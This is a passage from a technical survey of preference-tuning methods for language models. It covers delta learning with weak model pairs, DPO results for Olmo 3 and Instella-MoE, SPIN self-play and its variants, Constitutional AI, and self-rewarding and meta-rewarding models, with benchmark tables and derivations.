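where $E$ measures how far the difference in the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. In a space of many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so $E$ is close to zero for most pairs of teachers.

In Geng and colleagues' example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. The left side of the inequality is about 0.096, and the right side is typically about 0.013 in magnitude.

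The improvement is small. If $E$ is zero, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues in the same direction, the student eventually becomes little more than the difference between its teachers, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, lower than either teacher's. The theorem therefore supports a short step in the right direction, and a developer has to know when to stop. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models trained on similar text, or on each other's outputs, may well share errors.

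### The preference stages of Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE

Olmo 3 adopted the idea for its preference stage. SFT on reasoning from Qwen 3 32B had stopped helping the student, which had already trained on a great deal of similar reasoning, but pairing it with reasoning from Qwen 3 0.6B did help. Running RL after DPO gave the best results. The case differs from the Tülu experiments because Qwen 3 32B is a capable model. Olmo 3 therefore shows that a model can learn from preference pairs containing answers that no longer help it in SFT, but it does not show a student learning from answers worse than its own.

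In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (September 2026) used the same preference dataset to train a different kind of network. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. It has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for any one token. In the first attempt, DPO training appeared to run normally but left the model less accurate. The same recipe did not reduce the accuracy of a conventional model.

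The cause appears to have been load balancing, which adjusts the router so that no expert gets too many tokens. Liu and colleagues had tuned it for the much larger learning rates of earlier stages. During DPO, the weights changed very slowly, but load balancing kept moving tokens to other experts. By the end, the top-ranked expert had changed for 54% of tokens. With load balancing turned off, it changed for only 5%, and DPO improved the model. A drop after preference tuning can therefore come from the training set-up even when nothing is wrong with the data.

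Liu and colleagues tested both model families at each stage.

| Benchmark | Instella SFT | Instella DPO | Instella final | Olmo 3 7B SFT | Olmo 3 7B DPO | Olmo 3 7B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 43.0 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| IFEval | 81.5 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 77.3 | 90.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 40.9 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 51.4 |

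DPO raised both averages by about a point or less. Coding improved in both models, but both lost more than four points on IFEval. The shared preference data is the most likely cause of that loss, because the two students differ in design and earlier training. Later RL on instruction following made up for the loss. The AlpacaEval result for Olmo 3 is less certain, because Ettinger and colleagues reported a gain of almost seven points from DPO, but Liu and colleagues measured a small loss.

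Liu and colleagues did not report results for SFT on the chosen answers alone, so their results cannot show whether the rejected answers were necessary. Averages can also hide habits that such pairs pass on to a model, such as the increased sycophancy already mentioned for Olmo 3.

### Evidence that the chosen answer matters more

Pan and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion with the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They built datasets that separately varied the quality of the chosen answers and the gap between chosen and rejected answers, measuring both with a reward model. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. With identical chosen answers, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised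 it by 0.8.

Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO mostly teaches a model to resemble the chosen answers. They consider it unreasonable to expect the tuned model's answers to be much better than those. One of their own theorems, however, helps to explain how that can happen. If chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

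$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model writes the rejected answers and $\beta=1$, then $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the result is $\pi_w$, so the tuned model can do no better than the chosen answers. If a weaker model writes the rejected answers, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ don't cancel, and the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ can raise the probability of answers better than either model usually gives.

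Suppose the number of bold headings in an answer follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 3 in chosen answers, 2 in rejected ones and 5.9 in the reference model's own. Each additional heading multiplies the ratio of chosen to rejected probability by 1.5, and the tuned model's average becomes $5.9\times1.5^{1/\beta}$. That is 8.9 for $\beta=1$ and about 45 for $\beta=0.2$, both far above the chosen answers' average of 3.

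Pan and colleagues also studied training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. They proved that, for small $\beta$, this is close to SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rejected answers contributed very little in a test on UltraFeedback prompts, where this training scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and plain SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8.

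The earlier *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same concern about chosen answers with a rule for discarding pairs. Before each pass through the data, the current model answers every prompt, and the method discards a pair if a reward model scores the new answer above the chosen one. In experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, DPO was more sensitive to answer quality than RL with a reward model was, and filtering improved DPO's results on a dataset of mixed quality.

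They reason that because probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of a poor chosen answer takes probability away from good ones. Lowering the probability of a good rejected answer matters less, they argue, since the model still has many other good answers to give. If Geng and colleagues' explanation of their failed runs with the 72B model's answers is right, those runs may be a counterexample to the second point. The two approaches also conflict in practice, because a filter that removes chosen answers worse than the student's own would throw out many of the pairs from which the Tülu student learned.

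### What the gap teaches a reasoning model

An overall quality score reveals little about what a student model learns from a preference pair. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decomposing the Delta*, using mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answers. Their student, Nemotron-8B, solved 61% of the AIME 2024 competition problems. The chosen solutions came from s1-7B, which solved 18.5%, and the rejected ones from s1-3B, which solved 4.8%.

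SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the student worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek R1. This is some of the clearest evidence for delta learning, because the student was much better at these problems than either model that produced the pairs.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions but replaced s1-7B, the source of chosen solutions, with stronger models of up to 49 billion parameters. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but scores in science and coding rose steadily. Performance on the skill in the training data can therefore level off while other skills keep improving. Because stronger models also gave better chosen answers, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the gap and how much from absolute quality.

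To test how much correctness mattered, the team paired Nemotron-4B's solutions in all four combinations of right and wrong. The student started at about 71.1% in mathematics, and all four combinations raised its score, including preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, at 73.0%, while preferring one incorrect solution to another helped least, at 71.9%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the useful information is in the reasoning rather than the final answer.

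When Geng and colleagues reversed their pairs, the student got worse, as expected if the student learns from the gap between the paired answers. A less favourable reading of the gain from reversed correctness labels is therefore that some of the improvement came from DPO itself or from the choice of checkpoint. Lee and colleagues used the best-performing checkpoint before training converged, which could slightly favour every version.

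A language model also graded the solutions on five aspects of reasoning. The 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps were enough to raise the student's score on hard mathematics problems by up to 2.3 points, and 5,000 did about as well as all 16,500. The best single guide to useful pairs was the grade for whether each step followed from the one before. Choosing pairs by this grade gave many of the same ones as choosing by the grade for overall strategy, with 87% overlap among the top 1,000, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the student learned from.

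### When one pair of models falls short

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues challenged the recipe most directly in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026). They took the preference dataset for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. In a second version, they replaced these answers with chosen answers from Qwen3-4B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. They then trained six chat models on each version.

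| Student | Average before DPO | Change with judged answers from many models | Change with the Qwen3 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.2 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 36.0 | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.5 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

The judged data was better for every student. The team retested four of them with four other pairs of models, whose chosen answers came from models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two of these pairs matched or beat the judged data for Mistral 7B, but for each of the four students, the average gain over all the pairs was smaller than the gain from the judged data. The OLMo 2 student for which the prompts were designed gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost 0.1 on average with the single pairs.

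Curci and colleagues blame habits that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_w$ of its answers, and the rejected model in a share $p_l$. Someone who looked only at that feature could then guess which answer was chosen with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\lvert p_w-p_l\rvert.$$

If the shares are 80% and 40%, the guess is right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, because the same habit distinguishes their answers in every new batch. When a judge chooses between answers from many models, each model's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so its habits partly cancel out.

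The data fits this account. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than its partner's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of judged pairs. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and almost always for another. During DPO, students learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more accurately on single-pair data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match.

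This does not prove that formatting caused the poor results, because the team did not remove those features and retrain. They tested the idea indirectly by drawing answers from nine models, ranked by benchmark scores rather than by a judge. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B. It rose slightly for Qwen1.5-4B and not at all for Mistral 7B. More varied answers therefore made up part of the shortfall for three models, but the judged data remained better for all four.

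### Why the findings might differ

The dispute with Pan and colleagues is narrower than it looks. Even their smallest gap may have been too wide for a further increase to help, in which case both teams found the same plateau. Their weakest UltraFeedback pairs, with low-quality answers preferred to the worst ones, also improved the student on four of five benchmarks. Replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, the largest gain, but only 1.1 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, so how much the quality of the chosen answers appears to matter depends on the benchmark.

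Geng and colleagues' student scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval after training on about 265,000 pairs whose chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model. Pan and colleagues' student scored 36.5 with about 42,000 pairs that used the best answers they had. More pairs may make up for weaker answers, though the two studies also used different prompts.

The student's earlier training also affects how much preference data can add. Geng and colleagues' weak pairs raised an SFT checkpoint's score by 6.2 points, but raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chat model, by only about half a point. Most of Curci and colleagues' students were also finished chat models. Their OLMo 2 student was not, yet it gained nothing from single pairs, while a related 7-billion-parameter model gained five points in Geng and colleagues' experiment. Model size could explain this difference if larger students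 are better at distinguishing what makes an answer good from habits that happen to accompany it.

The choice of models could also explain the difference in results. In the Qwen 2.5 data that worked well, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so a student could not do well simply by writing more. Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 and Gemma pairs did allow this. Length cannot be the full explanation, though, because their OLMo 2 pairs had no bias toward longer answers and still performed poorly.

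Training settings may also explain the difference. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often damaged the student at learning rates that suited the judged data, so they had to search lower. Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used rates below $10^{-7}$. This fits the logistic-regression proof, in which a short step along the difference between two weak models helps and a long one does harm. Curci and colleagues never tried the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pair on their own students. Doing so would be the simplest way to find out whether the models, the students or the settings made the difference.

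## Self-play against a fixed dataset

SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, is the best-known method that keeps the chosen answers fixed while the model writes new rejected ones. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It needs no judge and no data beyond the SFT set. The name comes from programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against themselves. Unlike Go, where the rules determine the winner, SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as better than the model's.

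### One round of SPIN

Training starts from a model already trained with SFT. The model answers the prompts in the SFT dataset. Each of its answers becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and the dataset's answer becomes the chosen one. After training on these pairs, the new model answers the same prompts and the process repeats.

Write $\pi_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$, $y$ for the dataset's answer and $y'$ for the model's own. The new model minimises

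$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit, points out that this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. DPO trains on responses ranked by a judge, usually in one run with one reference model, whereas SPIN assumes the dataset response is better than the model's own and replaces the reference model after every round.

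### Why training stops at the dataset

Chen and colleagues proved that the current model is already optimal if its answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. The two answers in each pair are then interchangeable, so a score gap of $z$ is as likely as a gap of $-z$. Because the loss is convex, its average at $z$ and $-z$ is at least its value at zero, which is $\log 2$. The current model's loss is already $\log 2$, so no change to the model can lower it. If the distributions differ, a model that matches the dataset has a lower loss than the current one for a small enough $\lambda$, and training can continue. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the dataset's distribution exactly.

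Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model's performance, and suggest using a changing target to get past it. The SFT loss is also lowest when the model matches the fixed target, so in theory SPIN and SFT share a ceiling. SPIN may get closer to it because its pairs contain the mistakes that the model still makes after SFT.

For the loss above, the exact solution of each round is

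$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the dataset gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the model starts at 0.9 for the first. With $\lambda=2$, the new probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{0.9\times0.5}\approx0.67$ and $\sqrt{0.1\times0.5}\approx0.22$, so the first answer falls to 0.75. Two more rounds take it to 0.63 and then 0.57. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when $\lambda\ge1$, each round multiplies the KL divergence between dataset and model by at most $1-1/\lambda$, which is 1/2 here. In this example the divergence falls faster than the bound requires, from 0.51 nats to 0.14, 0.04 and 0.01.

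The rule takes no account of quality. If the first answer were the better one, these three rounds would make the model worse.

Chen and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ for most of their rounds, and at that value the exact solution overshoots. One round would cut the first answer's probability from 0.9 to about three in a billion, and the next would swing even further the other way. Real training avoids this because it uses a low learning rate and stops after two passes through the data, long before it reaches the exact solution. The theorem therefore identifies a fixed point, but the update rule poorly describes how the model changed in the published runs.

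### The Zephyr experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the 200,000 conversations in UltraChat200k. They sampled 50,000 prompts from that dataset and ran four rounds of SPIN. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs. They tested the models on the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, three of which appear below with the overall average.

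| Training | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 44.39 | 25.85 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs | 55.19 | 33.43 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
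| SPIN, then DPO | 60.07 | 37.98 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. TruthfulQA and GSM8K accounted for more than three-quarters of the total gain, while MMLU fell slightly. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds.

Changes in the training settings may partly explain the shrinking gains, which look like the approach to a ceiling. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second round and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last round. Both adjustments limit how much training changes the model, so a small final gain was likely however the model compared with the dataset. The leaderboard also tests the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem concerns answers to prompts like UltraChat's and does not limit scores in school mathematics or multiple-choice questions.

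Another epoch of SFT on the same conversations lowered the average score by 0.9 points, so SPIN seemed to get something from the data that further SFT could not. The new answers in each round were important, because when the team kept training on the first round's pairs, the score levelled off below the second round's.

The DPO model in the table started from the same model but was trained on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4. SPIN overtook it in the second round without any preference labels. After SPIN levelled off, DPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs still raised the average score by 0.89 points and the TruthfulQA score by five, so the plateau was a limit of this kind of self-play with this dataset.

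### Whose answers set the target

Chen and colleagues report that the UltraChat dialogues in this experiment came from OpenAI's Turbo models, though they also describe the dataset's answers as human and the fixed target as a distribution "generated by humans". The ceiling is therefore the level of another chat model, and some of the gain may have transferred from that model.

In one of the paper's examples, the starting model was asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel, and it invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, then named buses. After one round of SPIN, the model opened with the same disclaimer and gave a general description without figures. Learning to avoid invented facts in this way could account for part of the gain on TruthfulQA.

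A dataset's answer can be worse than the model's own. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraChat in which the prompt asks for a review of a newly bought item of clothing. The dataset's answer is a refusal, on the grounds of being unable to buy clothes, while a SPIN-trained model wrote the review. SPIN would treat the refusal as the preferred answer. In every round, GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers as equal to or better than the dataset's. For those pairs, SPIN trains the model to favor the dataset's answer over one rated equal or better.

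### Variants that steady the training

Two later teams reran SPIN for five rounds, and both found that scores peaked in the third round and then fell. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Mistral 7B in *SPACE*. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from Zephyr's SFT model in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and called their variant T-SPIN. Each team used 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged scores over ten benchmarks, but the benchmarks differed between teams, so only runs with the same starting model are comparable.

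| Method and starting model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral 7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral 7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Zephyr 7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr 7B | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Both teams attribute the instability to how SPIN compares answers. If the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two terms in the loss cancel and the pair gives no gradient. But two long chat answers are rarely identical, and when the model's answers only match the dataset's in distribution, the logistic loss still has a single minimum, at the current model. Noise is a more likely cause. As the true difference between the two distributions shrinks, random variation from sampling one answer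 per prompt makes up more of the training signal.

Short answers fit the teams' explanation better. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applied SPIN to spreadsheet formulas. The model's own formula matched the dataset's exactly for 71% of prompts at the start and 76% later, and these identical pairs provided no training signal. For roughly another 12% of prompts, the model's formula gave the correct result in a different form, but SPIN still treated it as the rejected answer. On a test set from another source, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed near 69%.

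SPACE scores the two answers separately. With $r(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$ and equal numbers of dataset and model answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))+\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big].$$

A pair of identical answers now has its lowest loss at $r=0$, which holds the model in place. Wang, Chen and colleagues proved that the optimum is again the dataset's distribution, and that a model which reaches it stays there. SPIN has the same stopping point, yet SPACE finished three points above SPIN's best round, so SPIN's plateau on Mistral 7B must have been below any limit set by the data. The probability of the dataset's answers rose during SPACE training but fell during SPIN training, where the gap grew only because the probability of the model's own answers fell faster.

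T-SPIN adds a third answer to each pair, written by the model before the first round. It treats the current model's answer as better than this old one, so training can still change the model when its answers are as good as the dataset's. This also means that training no longer stops at the dataset's level. In the two-answer example, a model that has reached 0.5 gives the second answer far more often than the original model did, at 0.1. The extra term therefore keeps making the second answer more frequent, past the dataset's level, much as DPO overshot in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings.

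T-SPIN also drops the reference model, which moves the stopping point again. Without the extra term, the exact solution of a round becomes proportional to $(\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$. A model that matches the dataset would therefore change in the next round. The new stopping point is proportional to $\pi_{\text{data}}^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, which is flatter than the data distribution. With $\alpha=1$, an 80–20 split in the data would become 67–33. Neither modification adds information about which answers are good, and Wang, Sun and colleagues list the fixed dataset as a limitation.

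Their results also cast doubt on the claim that SFT could not improve the model further. SFT on all 200,000 UltraChat examples raised the same kind of starting model's score from 38.56 to 42.01, higher than SPIN's in any round. Its GSM8K score rose by 16 points, whereas GSM8K fell by one point in the extra epoch that Chen and colleagues ran. T-SPIN used a quarter of the data and still scored 1.5 points higher than this SFT run.

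Li, Zhang and colleagues also compared SPIN with SFT on newer models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples, five random seeds and four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. After three rounds, SPIN's average was within 0.2 points of SFT's on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral 7B. Their variant, SPIF, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a fixed target score for each type of answer, so scores cannot grow without limit. SPIF beat SFT by 0.7 to 1.8 points. In a six-round run on Qwen3-4B, it stopped improving after the third round. They attribute this plateau to the imitation target, but did not test whether better target answers would have raised it.

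Other variants change which models supply the rejected answers or how far training can move the model. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) takes rejected answers from up to three recent versions of the model. Older versions eventually drop out, so a model that matches the dataset for several rounds can still stop changing at that point. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) reports better results with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If fixed, this penalty would normally stop training somewhere between the base model and the dataset.

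### Moving the target

Yang, Le and colleagues changed the target. In each round, a stronger model scores the dataset's answer and the student's, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. Once the student matches the dataset, its own answer will be the better one about half the time, so the chosen answers are better on average than the dataset's and training can continue. The limit now comes from the evaluator, as in other methods that use a judge, including those in which the model scores its own answers.

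The method also adds trainable noise to the reference model's probabilities for rejected answers, because SPIN's updates had almost stopped after the first round. The new model's answers had nearly the same spread of log-probabilities as the previous model's, and both were still far from the dataset's. This is further evidence that SPIN can stall well before it reaches its theoretical ceiling. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the Zephyr model trained with both changes had a win rate against the baseline 29.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The stronger evaluator added information that SPIN never had, so the result does not show that a model can pass its dataset's level unaided.

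## Models that write and judge their own training data

SPIN cannot improve a model beyond the level of its dataset because it always treats the dataset's answer as the better one. A developer can remove that limit by letting the model write both answers and decide which is better. Progress then depends on how well the starting model writes and judges answers.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this idea at Anthropic to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. They started with a model that had been trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The team then asked it to criticise its answer against one of 16 written principles and revise it. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 prompts.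 They then trained a new model with SFT on a mix of the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the less harmful one according to one of the principles. This judge was usually a separate pretrained model, so the new model did not usually label its own answers. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined data, and used its scores as the reward for RL.

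Crowd workers found the final 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was somewhat biased in the final model's favour, because the workers had instructions to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion. The SFT stage was partly meant to ease the coverage problem by reducing how much RL had to explore.

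The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful. Preference models trained on human labels scored each revision as more harmless and less helpful than the last. Too much RL caused over-optimisation, and the model began telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

### A small model's revisions

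Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B. Zhang first used SFT on GPT-4's answers to teach the base model to converse, then trained it on about 10,000 of its own revised answers to harmful questions. Zhang used GPT-4o rather than the student to label about 5,000 preference pairs, and replaced RL with DPO.

The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because the second-turn score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. The model showed signs of collapse, with some answers repeating the same polite closing sentences over and over.

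Zhang traced this to the SFT data. Many of the small model's revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and the student seems to have learned this repetition and generalized it to whole sentences. Zhang concludes that small models may write too poorly to improve themselves, and suggests having a stronger model clean the revisions first.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of model size, because Anthropic's version also used far more data and a different training method. Zhang also did not retrain on cleaned revisions to confirm the cause. The experiment is still an example of a flaw in SFT data that survived preference tuning with a strong judge. Both answers in each pair came from the same SFT model, so both may often have had the flaw, and GPT-4o was instructed to judge only which answer was less harmful.

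### Self-rewarding language models

Constitutional AI goes through its two stages once. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made the process repeat, with one model as both writer and judge. They gave Llama 2 70B two kinds of SFT data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written and human-ranked answers. One was a set of 3,200 good answers. The other was a set of 1,630 examples of scoring an answer out of five, which an earlier SFT model had written and the team had kept only if the scores matched the human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

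1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The current model scores each answer three times against a five-point checklist, and the three scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie. DPO on these pairs gives the next model.

| Measure | After SFT | After one round | After two rounds |
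|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and these win rates are not corrected for length. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. Scores in mathematics and factual recall fell slightly, so the improvement was mainly in chat.

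The judge improved without further training in judging, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to better instruction following in general. But the two rounds added only 3 points of agreement with human rankings, after the 1,630 scoring examples had added almost 14. So most of the judge's improvement over an ordinary SFT model came from human rankings. The rounds also relied on other models. Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training, and another chat model wrote the prompts.

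Preference tuning mattered too. When Yuan and colleagues added the model's highest-scoring answers to the supervised fine-tuning data but left out the rejected ones, the model did not improve.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from the idea that self-rewarding levels off because it trains the model to write answers but neglects its judging. Llama 3 8B Instruct writes seven answers per prompt and judges each one 11 times. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing its own judgements of the same answer to pick the more accurate one. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgements. To keep answers from getting longer, the method chooses the shortest answer with a near-top score and rejects the longest with a near-bottom score.

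The team compared this with self-rewarding under the same kind of length control. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

Better judging may not explain meta-rewarding's final lead of four points over self-rewarding. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, yet the two methods were almost level after the third, and most of the lead appeared in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. When each final model ranked answers from the original Llama model, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding judge 64.5% of the time and with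 the self-rewarding judge 64.4%.

The judge training stopped early because it was making the model's biases worse. After one round, the meta-judge, which compares the judge's judgements, preferred the one that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgements gave the same score, it picked the first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The meta-judge had the same problem as the judge it evaluated, because nothing outside the model corrected its biases.

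### How much a judge can add

These methods assume that a model can judge an answer better than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this assumption into something measurable. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers. A judge $g$ scores the answers, and a filter keeps those with high scores. If $f_g$ is the distribution of the answers that remain, the generation–verification gap is

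$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The gap is what the model would gain if training reproduced the filtered answers perfectly. If training falls short of that by up to $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed gain is the gap minus $\varepsilon$, so a judge that is only slightly better than chance may not be enough to improve the model.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the judge accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Then

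$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

With $p=0.6$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 77%. Filtering doesn't improve accuracy if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It also doesn't help on a problem where the model's answers are all right or all wrong, however good the judge is.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per problem. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. The gap, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew with pretraining compute, provided the judge reasoned in writing before scoring. When one model judged another's answers, the gap widened with a stronger judge but narrowed if the model writing the answers was stronger.

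The task mattered as much as the model. On Natural Questions, all the gaps were below one point, probably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised its accuracy by 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for some models to check.

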